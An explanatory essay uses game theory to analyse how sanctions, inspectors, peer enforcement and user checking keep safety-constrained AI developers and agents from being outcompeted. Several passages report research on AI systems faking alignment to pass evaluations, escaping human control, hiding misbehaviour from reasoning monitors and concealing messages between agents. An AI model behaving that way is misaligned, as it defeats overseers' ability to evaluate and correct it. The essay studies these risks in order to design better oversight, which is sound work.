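# Punishing unsafe AI developers and agents: when sanctions keep safety-constrained strategies from being outcompeted

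## How a safety cost becomes a competitive disadvantage, and what a sanction changes

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population when each behaviour's payoff depends on what others do. It began in biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), R. A. Fisher used the idea in 1930 to explain why many species have about as many males as females. When one sex becomes scarce, its members leave more descendants on average, which corrects the scarcity. Theorists call this frequency-dependent selection because a behaviour's advantage depends on how common it is. Social scientists later adopted the theory because it doesn't require genes. When firms copy a profitable rival's methods, the mix of methods in the industry changes, and the same equations describe that change.

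A developer that tests each model for months before release, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that passes up a profitable but dangerous shortcut, gives up an advantage that its rivals keep. Such actors are constrained, and actors that ignore burdensome safety rules are unconstrained. If strategies that earn more also spread, constrained actors should become rarer unless someone penalizes unconstrained ones heavily enough. The theory of punishment helps to work out how large the penalty must be and who bears the burden of imposing it.

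### What spreads among developers and among AI agents

Among developers, the strategies that spread are working practices: how long to test, which requests a model should refuse, how much computing power to set aside for safety research. A practice can become less common even if no company fails. A company that follows it can lose users or investment, and its own managers can shorten the testing schedule when they see a faster rival. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar loop for the models themselves. A high benchmark score brings a model users and funding, and the model then has more descendants, because developers build new models by training existing ones further.

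Copying is more literal among AI agents. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat the models of one family as a lineage that replicates through deployment and distillation (training a new model on an older one's output) and competes with other lineages for computing power, capital and attention. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that ordinary users influence which AI behaviour survives when they rate a model's answers during training and when they prefer one model to another. Users also copy each other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models a population in which users who do badly imitate those who do better, copying both their choice of AI assistant and the instructions they give it.

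Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They had twenty agents, all running the same Claude model, do arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero was replaced by a newcomer, which received a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In one version, agents paid one unit for every token they wrote (a token is a fragment of text, often a word). Average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although wrong answers earned no more than right ones. Working through a calculation step by step takes tokens, so agents that skipped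 the steps survived and correct answers became rare.

A second version of the market made tokens free and fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The two markets were about equally harsh at the start, when the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either, but different agents escaped the loss. In a third version, the experimenters replaced agents at random and accuracy, if anything, drifted upwards, so the rewording of prompts does not explain the collapse. The conditions made it easy for a fine to work, because the experimenters caught every wrong answer and agents with free tokens gave up nothing by being accurate. In practice, developers have to give something up to follow safety rules, and inspectors miss some violations.

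### The alignment tax

What a constrained actor gives up is called the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on an online forum with a long history of AI safety discussion, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people intend), compared with building an unaligned one. The definition covers developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money.

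Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, sorted these costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post that circulated in January 2023. A performance tax means the safer model does worse at something customers want. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing the safer model needs to catch up. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch. One example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though the products differed in other ways too.

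Delay matters most in a race. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) summarises a model in which development teams compete over many rounds for a large prize. A team that plays SAFE pays a cost each round and advances at speed 1. A team that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and advances at a speed greater than 1, so it saves money and tends to finish first.

The tax can be negative. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls it an "alignment subsidy" when alignment makes a system work better, and Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to raw models of similar size. Competition spreads such measures without any need for penalties. The difficulty is with measures that have a safety cost. This cost, c, is the payoff, speed or capability, expressed as a single number, that an actor gives up by accepting safety constraints.

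The cost c is a gap between rivals, so if every developer bears the same cost, none loses customers to the others because of it. Leike concluded that firms in a highly competitive market cannot afford a significant tax unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them. A small gap also compounds. Lo and Zhao consider one lineage that spends 5% of its resources in each training-and-deployment cycle on serving humans, and another that spends everything on its own replication. If humans treat both alike, the first lineage's size relative to the second falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 cycles (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077), or 25 years at two cycles a year.

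According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two broad responses to the tax. One is to get it paid, for instance through coordination among developers, and the other is to reduce it. Punishment belongs to the first because it leaves c unchanged and penalizes those who don't pay it.

### Why the benefits of safety do not cover its cost

Safety has benefits for the industry too, such as fewer accidents and a public that trusts the technology. The developer that pays for them gets only a part, because its rivals enjoy them as well. Economists study this situation in the laboratory with the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version whose numbers recur in later work such as *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*. Four players receive 20 tokens each.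 Each player decides, without knowing the others' decisions, how many to keep and how many to put into a common project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever gave it. A player therefore ends up with

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

A player who gives a token gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If all four players give everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If one gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. Switching from giving everything to giving nothing gains a player 12 tokens whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing. Four such players end with 20 each instead of the 32 they could have had.

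Lo and Zhao prove a corresponding result for AI lineages. Suppose aligned models make humanity larger or more capable, and humans then put more resources into AI. If those resources go to aligned and self-directed lineages alike, selection favours a zero share of aligned behaviour. Even an enormous benefit gives aligned lineages no competitive advantage, because self-directed lineages receive it too.

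### Two ways to punish

Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage, in which players saw what each of the others had given and could assign punishment points to one another. Each point took 10% off the target's first-stage earnings. The punisher paid one token for one point, two for two, four for three, and up to 30 for ten. This is peer punishment, meaning sanctions that individual participants impose at their own cost.

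Whether punishment makes free riding unprofitable depends partly on how many players punish. The free rider who earned 44 among three full contributors would have earned 32 by contributing too, so punishment has to take off more than 12. Two punishment points leave 35.2, which is still more than 32, but three leave 30.8. If each of the three contributors assigns one point, each spends one token. If one of them doesn't punish, the other two must spend more or free riding remains profitable. Theorists call an actor who follows the rules but leaves the cost of enforcing them to others a second-order free-rider. A player who cared only about money would never punish, since punishing brings in nothing, but real people did punish. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, 82.5% of players gave their whole endowment in the last round, whereas without the punishment stage more than half of all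 players gave nothing by the end.

The alternative to peer punishment is institutional, or pool, punishment, in which participants fund a sanctioning body in advance. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) distinguishes the two by when enforcers pay. Peer punishers bear a cost only when there is somebody to punish, while institutional punishers pay a fixed amount in advance, even if nobody breaks a rule. Advance payment also exposes those who do not pay their share, even when there are no violations. The two forms can coexist but sometimes conflict. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) allows for institutions that regard peer punishment as vigilantism and discourage it.

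For AI developers, a regulator with inspectors and the power to fine would be an institution in this sense. A laboratory that reported a rival for skipping tests, or stopped sharing research with it, would be a peer punisher.

### When a sanction tips the balance

A small model is enough to compare the two. Let x be the share of actors who are constrained, somewhere between 0 and 1. The replicator dynamics are a rule for how x moves: a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With two strategies, the constrained payoff exceeds the average by (1 − x) times the difference between the two payoffs, and the rule becomes

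dx/dt = x(1 − x) · D(x)

where D(x) is the payoff of being constrained minus the payoff of being unconstrained. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when one strategy has the whole population, because there is then no other strategy around to copy, and it is positive everywhere in between. So the sign of D(x) alone decides the direction. A positive D means that the constrained share grows, and a negative D means that it shrinks. The equation assumes a very large population in which anyone may meet anyone, which is a strong assumption for an industry with a handful of leading firms.

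The advantage of being constrained is

D(x) = q(x)F − c(x)

Here F is the size of the penalty, and q(x) is the probability that an unconstrained actor is caught and penalized. The expected sanction is qF, and subtracting the alignment tax c(x) from it gives D(x). Safety benefits that reach everybody cancel because they add the same amount to both payoffs. The enforcement threshold is the expected sanction at which the two strategies have equal payoffs, qF = c. In the public goods game without punishment, q is zero and c is 12, so D is −12 at every share.

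Now put in numbers. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured them: c = 10 and F = 40 throughout.

Suppose first that a regulator catches 30% of violators, however many there are. The expected sanction is 0.3 × 40 = 12, and D = 12 − 10 = 2. Because D is positive at every share, the constrained strategy gains ground from any starting point, even a single firm in a hundred, and eventually takes over. Lo and Zhao reach the same condition for AI lineages in their simplest case, where humans classify every model correctly. Aligned behaviour then wins whenever the penalty on self-directed models exceeds the cost of alignment. The margin in the example is thin. If the catch rate slips to 24%, the expected sanction drops to 9.6, D turns negative, and the constrained strategy loses ground from any starting point until it disappears.

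Suppose instead that detection depends on the constrained actors. Each violator deals with one other actor, picked at random. If that actor is constrained, which happens with probability x, there is a 50% chance that it notices the violation and a penalty follows. Then q = 0.5x, and D = 0.5x × 40 − 10 = 20x − 10.

| Constrained share x | Chance of catching a violator, q = 0.5x | Expected sanction | Advantage D when actors police each other | Advantage D with a regulator at 30% |
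|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2 | −9.8 | +2 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 5 | −5 | +2 |
| 50% | 25% | 10 | 0 | +2 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 15 | +5 | +2 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 19.8 | +9.8 | +2 |

Selection favours constrained actors when they make up more than half the population and removes them when they make up less. This threshold is called the critical share, x*. The general formula in *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2011) also gives one half for these payoffs. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) classes this situation as bistable, meaning that the population ends up all constrained or all unconstrained depending on where it started. Theorists call the strategy that wins from the larger range of starting points risk-dominant. Neither strategy qualifies when the critical share is exactly one half, but a penalty a little above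 40 would make the constrained strategy risk-dominant.

A strategy is stable when common if it resists a few deviants once nearly everyone uses it. Both arrangements meet this condition, mutual policing by the wider margin, because a lone violator among constrained actors faces an expected sanction of nearly 20, compared with 12 from the regulator. The constrained strategy has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an invasion barrier, meaning that it can withstand any minority of deviants up to a certain size, here half the population. It therefore survives small disturbances, but if a shock cuts the constrained share from 60% to 45%, the remaining constrained actors will abandon the strategy without any further push.

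A strategy can invade when rare if it spreads from a few users among many who do otherwise. The constrained strategy can do this only in the regulator's case. Under mutual policing, the first constrained firms bear the full cost of 10 while their rivals face almost no risk, because there is almost nobody to catch them. A larger penalty is a poor remedy. The critical share of constrained actors in this example is 20/F, which shrinks as the penalty F grows but never reaches zero. With one actor in a hundred constrained, F would have to exceed 2,000, whereas 40 was ample when nearly all were constrained. Invasion is a harder condition than stability because enforcement has to work before its enforcers are in place, not just afterward.

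Modest outside enforcement lowers the critical share considerably. If an inspectorate catches 10% of violators by itself and mutual policing adds 0.5x, the critical share falls from 50% to 30%. If the inspectorate catches 25%, the barrier disappears, and the regulator could in principle withdraw once the constrained share has passed one half.

The cost, written c(x), can also vary with x instead of staying at 10. A constrained developer loses fewer customers when fewer rivals offer an unconstrained product, and if it pays to punish violators, it pays less as they become scarce. Under mutual policing, adding an enforcement cost of 4 × (1 − x) raises the critical share from 50% to about 58%.

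People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do with it, and there are five main views. The first is that a large enough expected penalty is sufficient, and the second is that developers can enforce safety among themselves. The third is that only developers that break their own commitments should be punished. The fourth is that making safety cheaper does more than making penalties heavier, and the fifth is that enforcers grow weaker relative to those they sanction. The disagreement is over whether today's penalties exceed what safety costs, whether sanctions get turned against the safety-constrained, whether results for large populations hold for a handful of frontier developers, and whether AI agents punish and respond to punishment.

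## The view that a large enough expected penalty settles the matter

Deterrence theory treats skipping a safety test like any other offence, which people commit when they expect to gain from it. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that a person breaks the law if doing so brings more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. Offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. The idea is attractive for AI because a government would not have to persuade reckless developers to believe in safety, only ensure that they expect to lose more than they gain by being reckless.

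The size of the penalty follows from comparing two payoffs. Suppose that a developer earns V before it pays for safety. If it is constrained, it ends up with V − c. If it is unconstrained, it keeps V when it escapes detection, which happens with probability 1 − q, and V − F when an inspector catches it. Its average payoff is

(1 − q)V + q(V − F) = V − qF

Being constrained pays better whenever qF > c, which is the enforcement threshold. V doesn't affect this comparison, so a regulator needs to know only how much a developer saves by cutting corners, not how much money it makes.

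False accusations make the condition harder to meet. If inspectors also fine a share w of constrained developers by mistake, those developers earn V − c − wF on average, and the condition becomes (q − w)F > c. In the earlier example, with c = 10 and F = 40, a catch rate of 30% was enough. If inspectors also fine 10% of constrained developers, the penalty's effect falls from 12 to 8, which is less than c, so cutting corners is again more profitable.

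### Rare but severe penalties

Only the product qF matters in this calculation, so a government can make up for a low catch rate with a high fine. This saves money, because catching violators takes inspectors and courts, whereas a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the public. Becker worked out that if offenders respond only to the product, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. He suggested that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly and caught so few offenders.

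Becker allowed that offenders might respond to more than the product of a penalty's likelihood and severity. Severity matters more than likelihood in deterring people who dislike risk, and less in deterring people who like it. The estimates he had for seven American felonies suggested that the likelihood of conviction usually mattered more. It probably matters more for AI developers too, if they learn by copying each other. Suppose 20 unconstrained developers each face a 1% chance per year of a fine of 1,200. The expected sanction is 12, which is above the cost of 10. But in about 82% of years (0.99^20) nobody pays a fine, and a firm looking for a successful example to copy sees only rivals that saved money on safety. With a 30% chance of a fine of 40, the expected sanction is also 12, but fewer than one year in a thousand would pass without a fine.

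The severity of a penalty is also limited, because a firm can't pay more than it owns and governments hesitate to shut down a large one. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) doubt that a regulator could bar an established AI company from its market, citing Microsoft, which faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour and still operates in the same markets. They think slowing violators down with additional checks is more realistic.

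### Making compliance the best choice by rule

Some researchers now want to apply deterrence to AI agents directly. In the conceptual paper *Institutional AI* (January 2026), Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues argue that training alone cannot guarantee good behaviour, because a capable agent may pursue goals that its developers neither intended nor noticed. They therefore propose changing the payoffs of an agent's actions rather than its goals. An agent that would receive a payoff u from breaking a rule receives u − S once a sanction S is applied. If S is larger than the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule, no agent has a reason to break it on its own.

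Pierucci and colleagues do this with what they call a governance graph, a public diagram of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it between them. In one version, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended. Software checks logs of what agents do and say against a published list of forbidden actions, and moves violators to a more restricted standing. An agent can regain its standing by behaving well. Pierucci and colleagues think the warnings and fines are important because a system whose only penalty is suspension might scare cautious agents away from legitimate activity, while aggressive ones accept occasional suspensions as part of doing business.

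They prove that compliance is each agent's best choice when everybody else complies, so it is stable once it is common. This is weaker than their stated goal of making compliance a dominant strategy, which is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. An agent surrounded by violators may gain more by violating, for instance if it would otherwise lose a race to them, and S would have to exceed that gain too. They also assume that every violation is punished. If monitors miss half of all violations, the penalty has to be twice as large.

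It is easier to make punishment nearly certain for agents than for companies, because whoever hosts an agent can record every action it takes. But a log helps only if the monitor can recognize a violation in it, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves cite research on agents that hide messages to one another in innocent-looking text.

The strongest argument for outside enforcement, for both agents and developers, is that it works even when few actors are safety-constrained. An inspectorate with its own budget doesn't need constrained actors to police the others, so the first firm to accept safety rules is immediately better off than its rivals and doesn't have to guess whether others will follow.

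### When there are too few inspectors

That argument assumes that the regulator can carry out more investigations as violations increase. Suppose there are 20 developers and the regulator can carry out only four investigations a year. It receives good tips, so it investigates only violators, and every investigation ends in a fine of 40. Safety again costs 10. If four or fewer developers violate, each is sure to pay 40. If more than four violate, say m of them, each has a 4/m chance of being investigated. The expected sanction is then 160/m, which exceeds 10 only when m is below 16. With 15 violators it is about 10.7, and with all 20 it is 8.

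With the same law, fine and staff, the industry can therefore settle into either universal compliance or universal violation. If everybody complies, a lone violator loses 40 to save 10. When everybody violates, complying costs a developer 10 and avoids an expected loss of only 8. At least five violators would have to start complying together for the change to save them money. Constrained developers again have trouble spreading when they are rare, even though they do none of the policing, because violators protect each other by keeping the inspectors busy.

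Two more investigations a year would be enough to move the industry to compliance. Six investigations among 20 violators give an expected sanction of 12, so developers start to comply, and each one that does raises the risk for the rest. The regulator can then go back to four investigations, and even one a year would deter any group of fewer than four violators. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, by the criminologist Mark Kleiman (2009), summarizes a model of ordinary crime, built with Beau Kilmer, that has the same property. In that model, a temporary increase in enforcement can lastingly reduce violations if it tips the system from one state to the other, and the authorities may even punish less in total. Total punishment can fall in the example too, because a regulator with four investigations fines four firms every year indefinitely, while six a year for long enough would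 eventually leave no violators to fine.

Kleiman adds that authorities can produce the same effect without more capacity. One way would be to publish an order of priority and always investigate the first four violators on the list. The four developers at the top know they would certainly pay 40 if they violated, so they comply. The next four then face the same certainty, and so on down the list. This works only if the regulator can tell who is violating. If it picked four of the 20 firms at random, every violator would face a 20% risk and an expected sanction of 8, whatever the others did. That would deter no one, and the regulator would permanently need more than five random inspections a year to change this.

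Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015), in *First carrot, then stick*, calculated how much larger a penalty budget must be to start cooperation than to maintain it. In their public goods game, an institution divides a fixed penalty budget equally among the players who contribute nothing. In a group of five, a player who contributes one unit loses 0.6 on balance, the same proportion as in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. When all the others contribute, a lone free rider bears the whole penalty, so a budget slightly above 0.6 keeps everyone contributing. When nobody contributes, the institution needs a budget of 3 to penalize each of the five players by 0.6. Between those two amounts, both universal cooperation and universal defection are stable.

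As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose spending the budget on rewards while contributors are rare and switching to penalties once they are common. A fixed budget allows a larger reward per contributor when there are few contributors, and a larger penalty per free rider when there are few free riders. If rewards and penalties are equally effective, the best time to switch is when half the population contributes. For the group of five, this policy needs a budget of about 1.55 to get from no cooperation to full cooperation, roughly half of what penalties alone would need. However, their model assumes that the institution can identify contributors without error, so its budget is the only constraint.

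### How a harsher penalty can favour pretence

Evaluators of AI systems make mistakes, and Lo and Zhao show that these mistakes can put an upper limit on useful penalties as well as a lower one. In their model, humans classify each AI system as aligned or self-directed, and err with probability e. A system they classify as self-directed loses a share s of the copies it would otherwise have produced, because they limit its deployment or deny it computing power. Lineages of AI systems can respond in four ways, and the one with the highest growth factor (copies in the next generation per copy now) takes over. The table omits a multiplier that all four share. Its figures use Lo and Zhao's example, in which the error rate is e = 0.10 and the cost parameters are c = 0.10 for compliance, cD = 0.15 for looking aligned, and cE = 0.20 for escaping human control.

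| Type | What it does | Growth factor | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts its own replication first and risks the penalty | 1 − (1 − e)s | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | Really serves humans, at cost c | (1 − c)(1 − es) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | Stays self-directed but pays cD to pass as aligned | 1 − cD | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | Pays cE to replicate where humans have no control | 1 − cE | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

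A mild penalty leaves self-direction on top, as any deterrence theorist would expect. Compliance overtakes it when (1 − c)(1 − es) > 1 − (1 − e)s. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in s gives the lower bound:

s > c / (1 − 2e + ce)

Without errors, this condition reduces to s > c, the same enforcement threshold as before. An error rate of 10% raises the threshold from 0.10 to about 0.123, because some offenders escape punishment and some compliant systems are punished by mistake.

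The upper bound comes from comparing compliance with the cheaper of the two evasions. Compliance grows faster when (1 − c)(1 − es) > 1 − min(cD, cE), which rearranges to

s < (min(cD, cE) − c) / (e(1 − c))

In the example this is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. When s rises from 0.3 to 0.9, compliant systems do worse because evaluators wrongly condemn a tenth of them, and each wrong verdict now carries three times the penalty. Display systems are unaffected because evaluators never condemn them. Once s is high enough, systems that are good at passing the evaluation do better than systems that deserve to pass. This can happen without any system planning a deception, because lineages that happen to look aligned leave more copies.

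The economics paper *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) had already shown a related limit on fines, which is that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one if offenders can spend money to avoid detection. For evidence from AI, Lo and Zhao cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it.

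Defenders of deterrence can reply that this is a case for better evaluation, and the formulas support that reply. If evaluators halve their error rate to 5%, the lower bound falls to about 0.110 and the upper bound rises to 1.11. A lineage can't lose more than all its copies, so no penalty is too harsh once the upper bound exceeds 1, which in this example happens when the error rate drops below about 5.6%. At an error rate of 20%, the penalty must fall between 0.161 and 0.278, and above about 27% no penalty favours real compliance.

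Lo and Zhao use one error rate for both kinds of mistake, but the upper bound depends only on wrongful convictions. A developer or an agent with a good right of appeal therefore has less reason to fake compliance, even if inspectors still miss as many offenders. The upper bound also depends on the assumption that display always works. If evaluators detected display at least as often as they wrongly condemned compliant systems, display would cost more than compliance and give no extra protection from punishment, so no penalty could favour it. The danger arises only when a system built to look good is condemned less often than one that behaves well, which is quite possible when developers know the tests in advance.

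Accuracy does not help if pretending takes less effort than complying. At cD = 0.12, the upper bound in the original example falls from 0.556 to 0.222. At cD = 0.09 it is negative, and display outgrows compliance at every penalty, even if evaluators never condemn a compliant system. So evaluators have to judge honest systems correctly and also keep pretending difficult, for example by changing their tests often. Nobody has good measurements of the effort involved, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, so the direction of the effect is more credible than any particular number.

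### Users who check and auditors who get paid

Users, as well as regulators, can make unsafe AI unprofitable. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers who interact for ten rounds at a time. Users can adopt a system blindly, refuse it, or check it, which lowers their payoff, and reject it if it is unsafe. Some check less often after three safe rounds in a row. Developers choose between safe and unsafe systems, and incur an institutional penalty v when people use an unsafe one. No regulator makes decisions in the model, so v stands in for the expected sanction qF.

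A market in which users trust everything (blind adoption) and developers build safe systems is again stable only if v exceeds the safety cost c. If v is lower and unsafe systems are still somewhat useful, the market can settle on unsafe systems that everybody uses. If unsafe systems harm their users, the market can also settle, at any level of v, on developers building unsafe systems and users refusing them. The penalty doesn't change this outcome because it applies only to products that people use, and a developer that switched to safe systems would pay c and still have no customers. A large fine can therefore keep a trusting market stable but may not be enough to create one. However, in simulations with finite populations whose players occasionally try strategies at random, a penalty of twice the safety cost did make blind adoption dominant.

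Checking by users can also deter unsafe development when fines are weak. In one set of simulations, developers earned 4 per round from a user, safety cost 0.5, and the penalty for being unsafe was 0.1, a fifth of that cost. An unsafe developer earned 3.9 per round from a user who didn't check, more than the 3.5 a safe one earned. From a user who checked, it earned 3.9 once and then nothing, an average of 0.39 per round. When checking was cheap, developers converged on safe systems. When checking cost 0.5, the market cycled, because users stopped checking once systems were safe and developers then stopped making them safe. When it cost 1, safety collapsed and users left. Cheap ways for customers to verify safety claims could therefore make up for weak fines, provided that customers keep using them after years without trouble.

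Professional inspectors are also tempted to relax. Bova and colleagues study a proposal under which governments license private regulators, whom AI companies must hire. Each regulator chooses whether to be vigilant, which lowers its payoff by 1 and lets it catch 60% of unsafe companies, or lax, which catches none. Companies see this choice before they make their own. Some always play safe, some never do, and some are safe only if their regulator is vigilant. A company that is caught must continue at half the speed of a safe one.

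Bova and colleagues find that paying regulators a bounty for each violator they catch fails to encourage vigilance. Companies that notice a vigilant regulator behave safely, so the regulator has spent 1 on vigilance and earns no bounty. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator a retainer and taking it back if the government discovers a violation that the regulator missed. The table gives a regulator's profit under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

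| Companies | Bounty, vigilant | Bounty, lax | Retainer, vigilant | Retainer, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a vigilant regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

When companies watch their regulator, the retainer makes vigilance profitable for the regulator as long as the retainer is larger than the cost of vigilance. A bigger bounty would not help, because a vigilant regulator of such companies never collects one. In the simulations, the retainer led many regulators to become vigilant where companies would otherwise have taken risks that were bad for society.

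The retainer does not make vigilance permanent. If all companies are safe out of habit, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a vigilant one only 0.2, so regulators let their skills lapse and unsafe companies return. The retainer also does not easily make regulators vigilant when companies ignore them. A vigilant regulator then keeps its retainer only 36% of the time, the chance of catching both unsafe competitors, so the payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to cover its costs. Bova and colleagues advise against paying that much unless the risk to outsiders is large, because such a payment would also reward regulators for slowing down companies whose risks are worth taking.

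They compare this with a government agency that always inspects at the same 60% rate, assuming that the agency never becomes lax. The agency deters every company in the range where safety is worth its cost, but it also holds back many outside that range. The retainer works only if the government can find violations that its licensed regulators have missed, so the government has to pay for competent inspectors of its own in any case.

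## The view that developers can enforce safety among themselves

Rival developers may notice a safety violation earlier than a government inspector and know better which sanction would hurt. An inspector has to find out from the outside whether a developer tested its model properly, while rivals run such tests themselves, recruit each other's staff and often share suppliers and customers. The main reason to think they might act on that knowledge is a series of experiments in which people punished free riders at their own expense. The participants weren't AI companies, so applying the results to developers is an extrapolation.

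### What people do when they can punish each other

People might punish a free rider only because they expect to play with that person again. To test this, Fehr and Gächter ran two versions of their public goods game. In the partner version, the same four players stayed together for ten rounds. In the stranger version, the experimenters reshuffled 24 participants into new groups every round, so if punishment led a free rider to contribute more, mostly people other than the punisher benefited. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

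| Version | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Punishment tripled contributions among strangers and prevented the usual decline. In the published article, Fehr and Gächter add that players behaved much the same when they knew they would never meet again. Players mostly punished free riders, and punished the worst ones most heavily. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and lost about two thirds of that round's earnings. When the experimenters introduced punishment halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had paid a fine.

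Fehr and Gächter published a second experiment in 2002, which the mathematician Karl Sigmund describes in *Punish or perish?* (2007). Groups played six rounds without punishment and then six with it, and no player met the same person twice. Contributions fell in the first half and rose in the second, but average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, because both the fines and the cost of imposing them came out of the players' earnings. Sigmund expects average income to improve over time, since players rarely have to carry out a threat that everyone believes. Developers could likewise lose more from the early years of mutual enforcement than they would have lost from the violations it prevents.

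### Why enforcers lose ground to developers that merely comply

In the example used so far, safety costs 10, the penalty is 40 and each violator deals with one other actor at random. Suppose now that only some constrained developers act as enforcers. An enforcer that deals with a violator spends 5 on investigation, lost business or legal risk, and has a 50% chance of getting the violator penalized. The other constrained developers are second-order free-riders. The two kinds differ in only one respect:

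payoff of an enforcer = payoff of a second-order free-rider − 5 × (share of violators)

The same relation holds in the prisoner's dilemma model in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, with that model's cost of punishing in place of the 5. When 20% of developers are violators, an enforcer is one point behind. The next table shows two populations with that share of violators and leaves out benefits that everybody receives.

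| | 60% enforcers, 20% second-order free-riders | 40% enforcers, 40% second-order free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcers | −11 | −11 |
| Second-order free-riders | −10 | −10 |
| Violators | −12 | −8 |

When 60% of developers are enforcers, violators earn the least and become rarer, but enforcers also lose ground to the second-order free-riders. Once the violators have gone, all constrained developers earn −10, and nothing brings the enforcers' share back up. Whenever a few developers cut corners again, the enforcers lose earnings by punishing them, and their share falls a little further. When it drops below one half, violating earns more than complying, and violators spread.

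*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) finds the same erosion in a public goods game with fines. If players occasionally switch to free riding, the ratio of punishers to other contributors falls each time, until free riders take over. Punishers also can't get started, since the first enforcer in an industry of violators pays 5 for enforcement on top of the 10 for safety. Sigmund calls these problems the two evolutionary riddles of punishment, and most proposed solutions address only one.

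### Punishing those who do not punish

An obvious remedy is to punish second-order free-riders too. The cultural evolution theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed such rules in 1992. Among developers, the equivalent would be a shared reporting duty, under which a signatory that knew of a rival's violation and kept quiet would itself be in breach.

This rule makes punishment stable when enforcers are common, and the additional fine can be small. In the population with 60% enforcers, a second-order free-rider saves 1 point. If it faces the same kind of scrutiny as a violator, its chance of being caught is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so any fine above about 3.3 points removes the advantage, ignoring the cost of imposing it. The rule doesn't help enforcers when they are rare, since they would have even more developers to punish.

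There is also a regress, because somebody has to punish developers that punish violators but tolerate silence, and then somebody has to punish those who tolerate that. Sigmund notes that experiments had found no evidence of such higher-order punishment among individuals. He also discusses a model in which people copy common behaviour as well as successful behaviour. This conformity protects punishment once most people practise it, but makes it harder to introduce before then.

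This argument applies to bad rules as well as good ones. Boyd and Richerson acknowledge this in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, punishment can stabilize food taboos, clothing customs and even harmful practices such as female genital cutting. A group of AI developers could use the same reporting duty to enforce pre-release testing, a useless certification ritual or an agreement to keep accidents secret. Developers therefore need a process other than mutual enforcement to choose which norm to enforce.

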